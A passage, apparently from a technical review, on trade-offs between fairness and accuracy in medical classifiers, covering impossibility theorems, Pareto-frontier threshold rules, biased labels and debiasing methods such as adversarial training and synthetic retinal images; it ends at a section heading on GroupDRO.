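If a patient has the disease with probability p, flagging that patient is correct with probability p, and not flagging is correct with probability 1 − p. Accuracy is therefore highest when the classifier flags everyone with p above 0.5 and nobody with p below it. Reversing one of these decisions reduces the expected number of correct decisions by |2p − 1|.

Reversing the decision for a patient with a score of 0.6 loses an average of 0.2 correct answers, so the first option, which reverses 150 such decisions, loses 30. For a patient with a score of 0.1, the average loss is 0.8, so the second option, which reverses about 514 decisions, loses about 411. Parity reduces accuracy only slightly when the classifier can reach it by changing decisions about patients close to the threshold, but much more when it has to change decisions that were nearly certain. Sakata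 and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, find the same weight, |2p − 1| for a score of p, when they calculate how much accuracy a classifier regains as its fairness requirement loosens.

The argument also holds when the two kinds of error are weighted differently. If a missed case is worse than a false alarm, the best threshold is below 0.5, but moving away from that threshold still increases the total harm from errors.

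The disease is more common in group B, but parity can reduce accuracy even when prevalence is equal. *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (Dutta, Wei and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with exam scores that also works for a blood test. Suppose half of each group has the condition. Results average 4 among people with the condition in both groups, while among people without it they average 0 in the first group and 1 in the second. The standard deviation is always 1. The best cut-off is halfway between the averages, at 2 for the first group and 2.5 for the second. The error rates are then 2.3% and 6.7%, because the test separates ill people from healthy people less well in the second group.

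Equal sensitivity requires the same cut-off in both groups. Moving the first group's cut-off to 2.5 raises its error rate to 3.7%, and moving the second group's cut-off to 2 raises its error rate to 9.1%. Dutta and colleagues prove a general version of this result using Chernoff information, a measure of how well the best possible classifier can tell two distributions apart. If Chernoff information is lower in one group, equal opportunity makes at least one group's classifier worse than it could be.

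### Why the fairness criteria conflict

The hospital might want equalized odds instead. With two scores, the most accurate way to achieve them is to flag all the high scorers and 15% of the low scorers in group A, and 77% of the high scorers in group B. Sensitivity is then 66% and the false positive rate 24% in both groups.

If the groups are equally large, equalizing performance lowers overall accuracy from 79.5% to 73.5%, only one point better than flagging nobody. Flagged patients also no longer have the same chance of being ill in both groups, because 60% of those in group B are ill but only 41% of those in group A.

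Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that the last problem is unavoidable. The share of flagged patients who are ill is called the positive predictive value, or PPV. With prevalence p, the definitions alone give

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × sensitivity

In the original classifier, PPV is 60% in both groups, so the middle factor is 2/3. The false positive rate is therefore 0.25 × 2/3 × 60% = 10% for group A and 0.54 × 2/3 × 86% = 31% for group B, as in the table. If two groups have the same PPV and sensitivity but different prevalence, the first factor differs, so their false positive rates must also differ, except in trivial cases such as a classifier that raises no false alarms.

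Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica had reported that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as White defendants. The tool's makers replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were right. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended, so an equally reliable rating had to produce some imbalance in the error rates.

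Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related theorem about scores, without any threshold. They consider three conditions:

1. The scores are calibrated within each group.
2. Ill patients have the same average score in both groups.
3. Healthy patients have the same average score in both groups.

All three conditions can hold together only if prevalence is the same in both groups or prediction is perfect. The two-score classifier meets the first condition, calibration, but fails the other two. Scores for ill patients average 0.40 in group A and 0.53 in group B, and scores for healthy patients average 0.15 in group A and 0.25 in group B.

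In a group with prevalence p, let x be the average score of the healthy and y the average score of the ill. If the scores are calibrated, their average over the whole group equals p, so (1 − p)x + py = p. Rearranging gives x = (1 − y) × p / (1 − p). Two groups with the same x and y must therefore have the same prevalence, unless prediction is perfect (x = 0 and y = 1).

Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a classifier can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prevalence is nearly equal across groups or prediction is nearly perfect. This holds for any method of producing scores, including a doctor's judgement.

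These theorems concern conflicts between fairness criteria, although they are often cited as proof that fairness reduces accuracy. The hospital's first option, for example, gave both groups a sensitivity of 60% and a PPV of 60%, and left only the false positive rates unequal, at 10% and 22%. Reversing decisions that had been the best available caused the loss of accuracy.

### The Pareto frontier

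A hospital need not choose between full parity and none. In the two-score example, it could flag any share of the high scorers in group B. With equally large groups, the results are:

| High scorers flagged in group B | Sensitivity gap | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25.7 points | 79.5% |
| 90% | 17.1 points | 79.0% |
| 80% | 8.6 points | 78.5% |
| 70% | 0 points | 78.0% |

These rules lie on the Pareto frontier, the set of models that no available alternative beats on one of two aims without being worse on the other. Flagging 64% of the low scorers in group A also closes the gap but gives an overall accuracy of only 59%, so that rule is not on the frontier. Whether a rule is on the frontier does not depend on who gains and who loses, and here every step towards parity means missing more disease in group B.

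In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) prove that, for any yes-or-no decision, every rule on the frontier applies a separate threshold to each group's true probabilities. They measure performance by the value of the decisions to whoever makes them. Earlier proofs covered only exact parity in a few measures, while theirs also covers partial parity and worst-group performance.

The proof uses an exchange argument. In the simplest case, a rule flags some patients in a group but not others in the same group who have a higher risk. Moving flags from the lower-risk patients to the higher-risk ones, in proportions that leave the fairness measure unchanged, makes the decisions more valuable. Every rule except a threshold rule allows such an exchange. If many patients have exactly the threshold score, as in the two-score example, a threshold rule may flag only some of them.

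For demographic parity, Sakata and Fukuchi give a formula for the thresholds that simplifies to 0.5 + t / (2q) for one group and 0.5 − t / (2r) for the other, where q and r are the groups' shares of all patients and t is zero when there is no fairness requirement. If the first group makes up 90% of patients and t is 0.05, the thresholds are about 0.53 and 0.25. The smaller group's threshold moves nine times as far because changing its flagging rate by one percentage point alters fewer decisions.

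In Wilms and Heitz's theorem, the position of the frontier depends on how risk is distributed in each group, the values attached to decisions and the fairness measure. It doesn't depend on whether a developer changes the training data, the training method or the thresholds. Wilms and Heitz compared their rules with another team's training method for predicting income from census data. That method had no access to group membership, yet it ended up with roughly separate thresholds for the groups, presumably because the other data revealed membership. Leaving group membership out of a model therefore doesn't guarantee that it will treat the groups alike.

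The theorem assumes that the true probabilities are known, but a real model only estimates them. Sakata and Fukuchi note that adjusting the thresholds of a trained model often lowers accuracy more than training the model for fairness from the start. The theorem also covers only one fairness measure at a time, so it does not cover equalized odds. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the best classifier under several constraints at once, including equalized odds, for tasks with more than two possible answers.

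### When the frontier favours patients with lower risk

For most familiar fairness measures, such as sensitivity, the thresholds on the frontier flag the patients with the highest risk. Wilms and Heitz found that this isn't always true when the measure counts the benefit or harm of each decision. They describe a treatment that can save the lives of people who have a disease but causes severe side effects in people who don't. Each ill person treated counts as +1, each healthy person treated counts as −1, and fairness means an equal average benefit in both groups.

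In the simulated population, lowering the threshold for one group narrows the gap until the rule treats everyone in that group, including people who are almost certainly healthy. The rule then narrows the gap further by withholding treatment from the members of that group who are most likely to be ill. Among rules that close the gap completely, this one is worth much more to the decision maker than the best rule with ordinary thresholds.

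No doctor would accept such a rule. It equalises average benefit by wasting treatment on the better-off group and denying it to those who need it most. The rule's place on the frontier is a good reason to distrust the measure, which is based only on the gap between groups and so cannot distinguish this from helping the worse-off group.

### When fairness and accuracy rise together

The argument so far assumes that the labels are correct, that the classifier is already as good as its data allow, and that the test set represents the patients of interest. Critics of the supposed trade-off point out that these assumptions often fail where debiasing is most needed. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (Cooper and Abrams, 2021) criticizes researchers for treating fairness and accuracy as inherently opposed without examining that assumption.

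Biased labels are the clearest case. Suppose group C is identical to group B, except that a quarter of its ill members have no recorded diagnosis, regardless of their score. Among its high scorers, 60% are ill but only 45% have a recorded diagnosis. A classifier trained on the records gives these high scorers a score of 0.45, which is below the threshold, so it flags nobody in group C.

Now require the same sensitivity in groups B and C. If they are equally large, the most accurate way to do this is to flag the high scorers in both. For group C, the result depends on what counts as the right answer:

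| Group C | Accuracy against the records | Accuracy against true disease |
|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 74% | 65% |
| Flag the high scorers | 69% | 75% |

A researcher who has only the records would report that fairness lowered accuracy in group C by five points, when it had really risen by ten. Wick, Panda and Tristan argue in *Unlocking Fairness* that this mistake is common. They say researchers recognise biased labels as a source of unfairness when they design a model, then forget about them when they evaluate it. Their experiments varied the type and amount of bias. Once they took the bias into account, the conflict between fairness and accuracy disappeared, and the two sometimes improved together.

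Those experiments used synthetic data, so their results could be compared with the unbiased answer, which a hospital rarely has. The remedy also has to suit the type of bias. *How to be fair?* (2024) reports that most of the fairness methods in those experiments failed under selection bias, where the training data leave out some people more often than others. Reweighting the training examples corrected selection bias but not biased labels.

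A shortage of patients from one group can also make parity worthwhile. Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?*, study training data in which some groups are too small, while performance within each group is the same as in the patients the classifier will later serve. They derive the point at which requiring equal error rates starts to pay off. Suppose a classifier has an error rate of 10% in the majority and 30% in the minority, and training for parity gives 18% in both. The overall error rates are equal when the majority makes up

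(30 − 18) / (30 − 10) = 60%

of future patients. Above that share, parity increases the total number of errors, and below it, parity reduces them. If the training data were 90% majority and the clinic's patients are evenly split, a test on data like the training set would give the wrong answer.

Maity and colleagues found this pattern in the COMPAS data too. They trained one classifier with a strict equalized odds requirement and another with a loose one, using four groups defined by sex and race, and repeated the experiment 100 times.

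| Accuracy | Test set with equal groups | Test set like the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Strict requirement | 65.2% | 66.0% |
| Loose requirement | 63.4% | 66.8% |

The differences are small, but the order reverses. A simulation produced a larger effect. When the underrepresented group made up 2% of the training data but half of the test set, the ordinary classifier misclassified almost all healthy members of that group, and its overall accuracy was about 75%. Accuracy under the strict requirement stayed almost constant however small the group became.

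Full recovery requires that the best classifier for future patients itself satisfy the fairness criterion. With equalized odds, this is enough if the training data also contain the right overall share of ill people. Maity and colleagues also construct a case in which the best classifier is perfectly fair, yet enforcing fairness on biased training data makes the result worse.

If the training data contain no ill patients from a group, as in the retinal experiments, nobody can measure sensitivity for that group, so training cannot enforce a fairness requirement on it.

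Dutta and colleagues dispute the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. They prove that for any fair classifier that looks suboptimal on the available data, there are "ideal" data on which it is both fair and as accurate as possible. They argue that accuracy on the available data is the wrong standard if those data describe one group badly because of past disadvantage.

The proof is sound but has limited practical relevance, because it shows only that such ideal data exist mathematically, not that they describe any real patients. If a clinic's photographs of one group are blurred, a classifier that would be ideal for sharp photographs may still make more mistakes on the blurred ones. The theorem is more persuasive when there is independent evidence that the labels or the sample are wrong.

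### Which gaps can close without a cost?

Chen and colleagues offer a more practical way to approach the problem. They divide each group's error into three parts:

- **Noise** is the error that even the best possible classifier would make with the same inputs.
- **Bias** is the extra error that arises because the typical trained model differs from the best possible one. Here the word has its statistical meaning and implies nothing about prejudice.
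- **Variance** is the error that arises because the model changes with the particular patients in the training data.

With suitable weights, the parts add up, so the gap between groups 0 and 1 is

gap = |(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|

where N, B and V stand for noise, bias and variance. Each part has a different remedy. More patients from the affected group reduce variance, and a more flexible model can reduce bias. Only additional measurements reduce noise. If two groups differ in noise, Chen and colleagues show, nobody can remove the gap without new information or without making the model worse than the best possible one for at least one group.

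In the two-score example, the classifier is already the best possible for its inputs. Its error rates, 16% in group A and 25% in group B, come entirely from noise, so training it on more patients would not narrow the gap.

A second measurement could change that. Suppose a new blood test picks out 100 of the 800 low scorers in group A, and 60 of those 100 are ill. The risk among the other 700 falls to about 3%. If the hospital also flags these 100 patients, sensitivity in group A rises from 60% to 90%, slightly above group B's 86%, and accuracy rises from 84% to 86%. Reaching nearly the same sensitivity by lottery had reduced accuracy to 43%. But the false positive rate in group A also rises, to 15%, and the accuracy gap grows by 2 points.

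Dutta and colleagues prove that an extra measurement helps only when it carries information about the disease, within that group, that the existing inputs do not already contain. For example, a more careful examination could add a lot where another photograph with the same blur might add little.

To find out how much of a gap more data could close, Chen and colleagues train the same kind of model on larger and larger samples and fit a curve to each group's error:

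error = α × n^(−β) + δ

Here n is the number of training examples, and α, β and δ come from the fit. The first term shrinks as n grows. The last term, δ, is the error that would remain with unlimited data of the same kind, and combines noise with any lasting bias. In a test predicting income from census data, the gap between men and women in missed high earners fell by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. The curves suggest that unlimited data would still leave a gap of about 4 percentage points in missed high earners and 8 in false positives.

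They also predicted deaths in hospital from the notes of 25,879 intensive-care patients in Boston. Error rates differed between five ethnic groups, and some of the differences shrank with more training data. Death rates clearly didn't explain all of the differences, because Black and Hispanic patients had very different error rates but similar death rates (10.9% and 10.3%). Among cancer patients, the error rate ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups. Such a large difference suggests looking for missing information about these patients, such as the stage of their cancer.

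Noise is hard to estimate for images and long medical records because nobody knows how well the best possible classifier would do. A large gap that persists after one round of retraining is therefore weak evidence that it is unavoidable.

### When is the cost unavoidable?

Parity is certain to cost accuracy only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The labels are correct.
2. The test set has the same mix of groups and disease as the patients whom the classifier will serve.
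3. The classifier is already the best possible one for its inputs.
4. Nobody can add a measurement that separates ill from healthy patients better.
5. This best classifier violates the chosen form of parity.

The fifth condition depends on the fairness measure. The two-score classifier already has equal PPV, so a hospital that wanted only equal PPV would lose no accuracy. Requiring equal sensitivity lowers overall accuracy by 1.5 points, and requiring equalized odds lowers it by 6.

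If one of the first four conditions fails, the loss of accuracy may be avoidable, but new measurements and more patients cost money, and a badly chosen method can lose accuracy even when a better one would gain it. Trials of debiasing methods usually compare a few trained models on one test set. Such a trial can show that a particular method reduced accuracy on those data, but showing that every method must do so would require evidence that the first four conditions hold.

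## Can changing the training improve fairness and accuracy together?

Few trained classifiers are as accurate as their data allow, and the shortfall is often larger for some groups. Better training can then help the group with the larger shortfall without making anyone else worse off. Developers mainly try to do this in two ways. They can change the training data by repeating images from a small group, collecting new ones or generating synthetic ones. They can also remove information about the patient's group from the classifier's internal representation, which is the list of numbers that a neural network computes from an image and then converts into a score.

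Both methods are meant to stop the classifier from relying on a misleading link between group and disease. The retinal baseline, for example, appears to treat dark pigmentation as a sign of health. Adding synthetic images of diseased darker retinas makes that shortcut produce errors during training, and hiding pigmentation prevents the classifier from using it.

### How an adversary hides the group

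Paul and colleagues tried both methods on retinal photographs, separately and together. They call the combination TARA, for "training and representation alteration". To hide the group, they train the classifier F alongside a second network A, the adversary. The classifier computes a representation R from the image X and uses it to predict the disease status Y. The adversary receives R and the true disease status, and predicts the group S. The objective is

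min_F max_A H(Y; F(X)) − β H(S; A(R, Y))

H is the cross-entropy, which for one patient is −log of the probability that a network gave to the correct answer. It is 0.11 for a probability of 90% and 0.69 for a probability of 50%.

The first term measures the classifier's errors in diagnosis, and the second, which is subtracted, measures the adversary's errors in predicting the group. The adversary maximises the expression by predicting the group well. The classifier minimises it by diagnosing well and making the adversary predict badly. The weight β sets how much diagnostic performance the classifier gives up to worsen the adversary's predictions.

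Suppose the classifier gives the right diagnosis a probability of 90%, and the adversary gives the right group 90%. Another representation would lower the adversary's probability to 50%, but it would also lower the classifier's to 80%. With β = 0.1, the expression is 0.09 for the original representation and 0.15 for the alternative, so the classifier keeps the group information. With β = 0.5, the values are 0.05 and −0.12, so it discards the information. The classifier switches at about β = 0.2.

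The adversary is given the true disease status, which changes the kind of fairness the training aims for. When a disease is more common in one group, any representation that detects the disease also carries information about the group. An adversary without the disease status could use that information to predict the group, and the classifier could prevent this only by detecting disease less well, so that version aims at demographic parity. An adversary with the disease status gains only from group differences among patients with the same status, so it pushes the classifier towards equalized odds.

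### TARA on retinal photographs

Paul and colleagues removed diseased darker retinas from the training data, much as Burlina and colleagues had done, and replaced them with synthetic images made by the same general method. They built two versions of the combined model, one in which the adversary received the synthetic images and one in which it received only real images. They built the second version because they feared that the adversary would magnify any flaws in the synthetic images. This fear is reasonable because every diseased darker retina in the training data was synthetic, so an adversary could have identified the group by detecting traces of the image generator.

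This table gives the results on 400 photographs, with groups defined by a clinician's race labels. The margins are for 95% confidence.

| | Overall accuracy | Accuracy gap | Accuracy in worse-served group | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 71.8% ± 4.4 | 10.5 ± 8.8 points | 66.5% | 0.77 |
| Synthetic data | 73.3% ± 4.3 | 7.5 ± 8.6 points | 69.5% | 0.79 |
| Adversary | 76.0% ± 4.2 | 5.0 ± 8.5 points | 73.5% | 0.84 |
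| Both | 76.5% ± 4.2 | 4.0 ± 8.3 points | 74.5% | 0.86 |
| Both, synthetic images kept from the adversary | 78.8% ± 4.0 | 0.5 ± 8.0 points | 78.5% | 0.87 |

The last model closed the gap while raising accuracy for both groups, by 12 points for patients labelled Black and by 2 points, from 77% to 79%, for other patients.

The evidence that accuracy rose is stronger than the evidence that the gap narrowed. Assuming the models' errors are independent, the 7-point rise in overall accuracy has a margin of error of about 6 points, while the 10-point fall in the gap has a margin of about 12. Most differences between neighbouring rows are far too small to rank the methods.

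Each method's contribution is clearer on a second test set of 2,400 photographs, with groups defined by pigmentation. Accuracy was 70.0% for the baseline, 71.5% with synthetic data and 76.1% with the adversary, each with a margin of error of just under 2 points. The two combined models reached 78.0% and 77.5%. Most of the improvement came with the adversary. Synthetic data alone did little for accuracy, and AUROC fell slightly, from 0.786 to 0.773.

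The adversary was also the riskier method. Paul and colleagues tried β = 0.5 and β = 1.0 and reported whichever gave the better accuracy. At 1.0, accuracy fell to about 60% for the adversary alone and for the combined model whose adversary saw synthetic images, on test sets where guessing would give 50%. The accuracy gaps stayed about the same, so the larger penalty greatly reduced accuracy without improving parity. The combined model whose adversary saw only real images did best at 1.0, although the adversary-only model had used the same real images. Synthetic images may have kept the combined model's classifier from collapsing, but repeated training runs would be needed to establish that.

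Keeping synthetic images from the adversary also mattered in a test that involved telling older people from younger ones in celebrity photographs. The training data contained no older people with darker skin. The combined model lowered accuracy from 74.4% to 69.6% when the adversary received synthetic faces, and raised it slightly, to 75.1%, when it did not.

### Trained on pigmentation, tested on race

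The adversary never saw the race labels in the table above. Paul and colleagues trained it to predict a measure of pigmentation, the individual typology angle, which a computer can calculate from the photograph:

angle = (180 / π) × arctan((L − 50) / b)

L is the lightness of a pixel, and b is its position on a scale from blue to yellow. A larger angle means a lighter colour. If b is 30, a lightness of 65 gives an angle of 27° and a lightness of 55 gives 9°. The researchers averaged the angle over each retina, leaving out the background and glare, and classed a retina as dark if its average was 19° or less.

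Debiasing against this measure also narrowed the gap between race labels. Paul and colleagues conclude that pigmentation is the main cause of the bias and that the angle can stand in for race. Such a substitute would be useful because fewer than 20% of public retinal collections record characteristics such as age, sex or ethnicity, according to Rajesh and colleagues.

The evidence for the conclusion is weak. The clinician used pigmentation as one sign in assigning the race labels, and the researchers chose the 19° cutoff partly to match those labels. The two groupings were therefore bound to agree to some extent. The correlation changed little for cutoffs between 15° and 24°, so the exact cutoff probably doesn't matter much.

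The baseline results also fit the conclusion poorly. If pigmentation were the main cause, the accuracy gap between pigmentation groups should be at least as large as the gap between race labels, but it was only 3.5 ± 3.7 points, compared with 10.5. The training data should also have narrowed the race gap, because the researchers excluded patients by pigmentation and so left in some diseased retinas from patients labelled Black. The difference between the two gaps may be due to chance, since they come from different test sets and their margins overlap. Still, a developer who checked only the pigmentation groups would have found no significant gap and might have seen no reason to debias the classifier.

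The angle is less reliable because it includes lightness, which depends on how well the camera lit the eye. Rajesh and colleagues left lightness out of their pigment score, and when they added it back, agreement between a person's two eyes fell from 0.79 to 0.76. Ethnic groups also overlap widely in pigmentation, so parity between pigmentation groups can't guarantee parity between ethnic groups.

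### Synthetic images for other diseases

Synthetic data helped more in classifying age-related macular degeneration. Joshi and Burlina used it without an adversary. Overall accuracy rose from 71.8% to 82.8%, accuracy improved for both groups, and the gap between them fell from 17.5 percentage points to 5.8.

The baseline's training data held 1,843 diseased retinas, all from Caucasian patients, and 5,529 healthy ones from both groups. Adding synthetic images of diseased retinas from the other group would have raised the diseased share from a quarter to a half, which can by itself make a classifier predict disease more often. That can't explain the whole improvement, because specificity rose from 84% to 92% along with sensitivity, and AUROC rose from 0.80 to 0.92.

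The main test set had only 77 images of each kind. Joshi and Burlina also tested the classifier on 614 other images of African American patients with the disease. It caught 54% of these cases, compared with 43% for the baseline. To reach its 79.9% accuracy for African Americans on the main test set, it must have caught at least 60% of such cases there, so that set probably overstated its performance a little. Missing 46% of cases is a poor result for a screening tool.

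Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, used a newer kind of image generator, the diffusion model. It learns to remove noise from images in small steps, and can then turn pure noise into a new image with a chosen diagnosis and group. The researchers sampled the groups equally for every diagnosis, so that group said nothing about disease in the synthetic images, and added these to the real training data. They tested the method in three fields:

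- **Pathology.** The task was to find breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. The groups were hospitals, whose slides differ in staining. The accuracy gap between the best and worst of three hospitals shrank by 20 points. At a new hospital, the best model was 48.5% better than a plain baseline in relative terms, but only 3.2% better than one trained with random colour changes, a much simpler remedy.
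- **Chest X-rays.** On images from a different source, average AUROC for five conditions rose by a relative 5.2%, and the gap between the sexes shrank by 44.6%. On images like the training data, the gap between races shrank by 31.7%.
- **Dermatology.** When the training data held at most 100 images of the less common sex, sensitivity for high-risk conditions rose by a relative 27.3% on similar patients and 63.5% on Australian images. Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2023), in a preprint with the same title, report that the gap between the sexes on the Australian images became 7.5 times smaller.

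There is reason for some caution about the dermatology gains. The sex that was scarce in the training data was over-represented in the Australian test set, so any improvement for that group had a large effect on the overall result. The image generator had also been trained on unlabelled Australian images. The preprint lists four conditions as high-risk, including hives, and the journal article lists three, yet both report the same percentages.

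In the preprint, three dermatologists judged 488 synthetic images and found half of them too poor for a diagnosis. Their diagnoses matched the intended ones for 56% of the synthetic images, about the same as the 54% that dermatologists achieved on real photographs. Synthetic images helped most when real ones were scarce, but Ktena and colleagues mention a minor decline in performance when the smaller group had up to 1,000 real images.

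Later work on synthetic data has focused on chest X-rays. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) argues that training methods designed for fairness often fail on new data and can lower overall performance. It proposes synthetic X-rays with finely controlled features. *Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance* (2026) reports gains in both fairness and diagnostic performance.

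### Can anyone remove group information from an image?

Hiding a patient's group from a classifier is harder than it looks. Some researchers convert retinal photographs into maps of the blood vessels before training, partly because they believe this removes pigmentation. Coyner, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Not Color Blind*, tested that belief with 4,095 photographs of 245 premature babies, 94 Black and 151 White. None of the babies had abnormal vessels when photographed, so a classifier could not use signs of disease to identify their race.

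A neural network produced a greyscale vessel map from each photograph. The researchers then removed more detail from the maps by making every vessel pixel equally bright and then thinning every vessel to a line one pixel wide. They trained a separate classifier on each type of image to tell Black babies from White babies.

| Image | AUROC per image | AUROC per baby |
|---|---|---|
| Colour photograph | 0.999 | 1.000 |
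| Grey vessel map | 0.959 | 0.995 |
| Equal brightness | 0.974 | 0.999 |
| Lines one pixel wide | 0.944 | 0.990 |
| Only the faintest pixels of the grey map | 0.905 | 0.965 |

The images in the last row look completely black to a human. Race became unpredictable only after the researchers deleted nearly everything, including the vessels a doctor would need to see.

Coyner and colleagues suggest that the vessels of Black and White babies may really differ, or that the network that drew the maps may have drawn them differently. They favour the second explanation, because 93% of the babies in the network's training data were White and it marked more of the major vessels in White babies' eyes. But the network had worked from grey images with adjusted contrast, and they say that this explanation doesn't fully account for their results. The published version, *Association of Biomarker-Based Artificial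 Intelligence with Risk of Racial Bias* (Coyner, Singh and colleagues, 2023), concludes that removing information about race from retinal photographs can be very challenging, and that developers should test performance in each group whatever method they use.

Vessel maps may be an unusually difficult case. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* found that race was much easier to predict from heart MRI scans than from hand-drawn outlines of the heart. The classifiers had relied mostly on regions outside the heart, such as the fat under the skin. Cropping the scan tightly around the heart made race harder to predict and removes little that a doctor needs, but cropping a retinal image can't remove its pigmentation.

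These results also mean that if the adversary in TARA can't guess the group, the group information isn't necessarily gone, because another network might still find it. But a classifier can carry group information without misusing it. Coyner and colleagues note that disease detectors based on these vessel maps have performed well in various populations.

### How hiding the group can discard signs of disease

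Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023) argue in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* that completely removing demographic information is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness.

If the representation contains no information about the group, the classifier must satisfy demographic parity, even when the disease is more common in one group. Petersen and colleagues cite a theorem that the two groups' error rates must then add up to at least the difference in prevalence. If 20% of one group and 10% of the other have the disease, the two error rates must total at least 10 percentage points.

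An adversary that receives the disease status as input, like the one in TARA, avoids this problem but creates another. It requires the distribution of representations to be the same in both groups among ill patients and among healthy patients. Suppose 60 of 100 ill patients in group A have severe disease, compared with 30 of 100 in group B. An adversary could then use signs of severity to predict the group. To prevent that, the classifier must represent at least 30 of these patients wrongly, for example by treating 30 mild cases in group B as severe. The scores also can't remain calibrated in both groups, except in unusual cases.

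Image quality causes a similar problem. If breast tissue obscures part of a chest X-ray, a good classifier should make a less certain prediction for that patient. An adversary would penalise the difference in certainty because it reveals the patient's sex. To hide the difference, the classifier may have to treat similar images differently depending on the group, which is close to the discrimination the method is meant to prevent.

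Petersen and colleagues also suggest that letting a network encode group-related features could help. A classifier could learn the aspects of sex or ancestry that matter for a disease and treat them as matters of degree, which might make it work better for people who fall between the usual categories. They call this a highly idealised view.

Petersen and colleagues' argument is strongest against removing all group information from a representation. They accept that a milder penalty may help if it only stops the representation from revealing the group more than necessary, and that such methods can be useful when a new population has no labelled data. TARA's results at the two values of β fit this distinction between mild and strict penalties. For groups on which a classifier performs poorly, however, Petersen and colleagues consider balanced training data, targeted data collection and checks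 for biased labels more promising.

### When hiding the group can raise accuracy

Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, prove that hiding the group can't help if the test patients resemble the training patients in every respect. They divide the information in an image into features caused by the disease and features related to the group, and reason as follows:

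1. An ideal classifier encodes group-related features only if they help it predict the labels in the training data, beyond what the disease features already tell it.
2. Hiding the group therefore removes something only when those features help.
3. If the test data follow the same pattern, the features help there too, and removing them discards useful information.

Unlike an ideal classifier, a network trained on a few thousand images may learn group-related features that predict nothing, so hiding them might help. Jones and colleagues tested this with 660 training runs on chest X-rays, skin images and retinal photographs, covering 11 combinations of data and patient grouping. When training and test data were alike, using an adversary to hide group-related features left accuracy roughly unchanged or lowered it in both groups for all 11 combinations.

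*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) reports a more favourable result. Removing demographic shortcuts could narrow fairness gaps on data like the training data while maintaining performance. But other clinically important measures got worse, and the fairness did not transfer to new settings.

The proof leaves room for improvement when the training data contain a misleading pattern that is absent from the patients the classifier will serve. Jones and colleagues tested this by altering one group's training images, removing some of its patients or corrupting its labels, and then testing on undamaged data. Hiding the group improved accuracy for the damaged group only when its images had been altered and a network could easily recognise the group. It gave little benefit when patients were missing or labels were wrong. When the group was hard to recognise,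 hiding it often made both groups much worse off, perhaps because traces of the group were mixed up with signs of disease.

TARA satisfies the condition in the proof, since its training data linked dark pigmentation to health and its test data did not. Yet one would not have predicted its success from these experiments, because the problem TARA had to handle was missing patients. The difference may arise because TARA's adversary had access to the disease status, while the one in Jones and colleagues' main experiments did not. If every darker retina in the training data is healthy, signs of disease reveal that a retina is light, so an adversary without the disease status forces the classifier to discard information about disease as well. Pigmentation is also very easy to recognise in a retinal photograph, which favours TARA. Its gains were reported by one research group, using data with an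 artificially extreme gap, so another team should repeat the experiment before developers rely on the method.

A gentler approach is to weaken suspicious features without erasing them. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RED-Sphere*, do this for retinal scans, and warn that blindly removing appearance can suppress evidence of disease, since lesions and blood vessels both show up as edges and texture. Their method estimates a mask M, between 0 and 1, that marks where the network may be relying on such features, and multiplies the network's features by

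1 + ρ − αM

where α sets how strongly the mask weakens a feature and ρ preserves part of the original. With α = 0.5 and ρ = 0.2, for example, an unmasked feature is multiplied by 1.2 and a fully masked one by 0.7, so a lesion under the mask can still influence the diagnosis.

The method needs no group labels. Lin and colleagues trained ten types of network on White patients only and tested them on Asian and Black patients, for both macular degeneration and diabetic retinopathy. The F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of flagged patients who are ill, improved in all 20 comparisons. The average gains were small, at 1.3 points for macular degeneration and 3.0 for diabetic retinopathy. The results cover only the groups left out of training, so we cannot tell from them whether the gap between those groups and White patients narrowed.

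## What have comparisons of debiasing methods found in clinical data?

Developers can also build fairness into the training objective. In *Addressing fairness issues in deep learning-based medical image analysis*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2024) reviewed 63 studies and found that 24 of 43 attempts to reduce unfairness changed the training procedure, while the rest changed the data beforehand or the outputs afterwards. Inventors usually test their own methods, so comparisons of many methods on the same data are stronger evidence than a single success. The first large comparisons were discouraging. Inventors of newer methods report much smaller losses of accuracy, partly because these methods require less parity and partly because of how the inventors measured the loss.

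### How a fairness penalty works

Ordinary training minimises a prediction loss L, such as cross-entropy. A fairness penalty adds a second term:

min L + λR

R measures how far the model is from the chosen form of parity, and λ sets how much that matters. With λ = 0, training ignores fairness. For equal opportunity, R can compare the average scores of ill patients:

R = Σ_g (m_g − m)²

Here m_g is the average score of ill patients in group g, and m is the average score of all ill patients. A penalty for equalized odds adds the same sum computed over healthy patients. A penalty for demographic parity compares the groups' average scores over all patients, ill or healthy.

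The two-score classifier described earlier gives ill patients an average score of 0.40 in group A and 0.53 in group B. The average for all ill patients is 0.48, so R is about 0.009, while the cross-entropy is about 0.45. With λ = 0.001 the penalty is negligible, but with λ = 10 it adds about 0.09, or about a fifth of the cross-entropy.

The model could remove this penalty by giving the high scorers in group B a score of 0.45 instead of 0.6. Ill patients would then have an average score of 0.40 in both groups. The change raises the cross-entropy by about 0.011, so it lowers the total loss once λ exceeds about 1.3. But the new score is wrong, because 60% of the high scorers in group B are ill.

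### How GroupDRO reweights the groups

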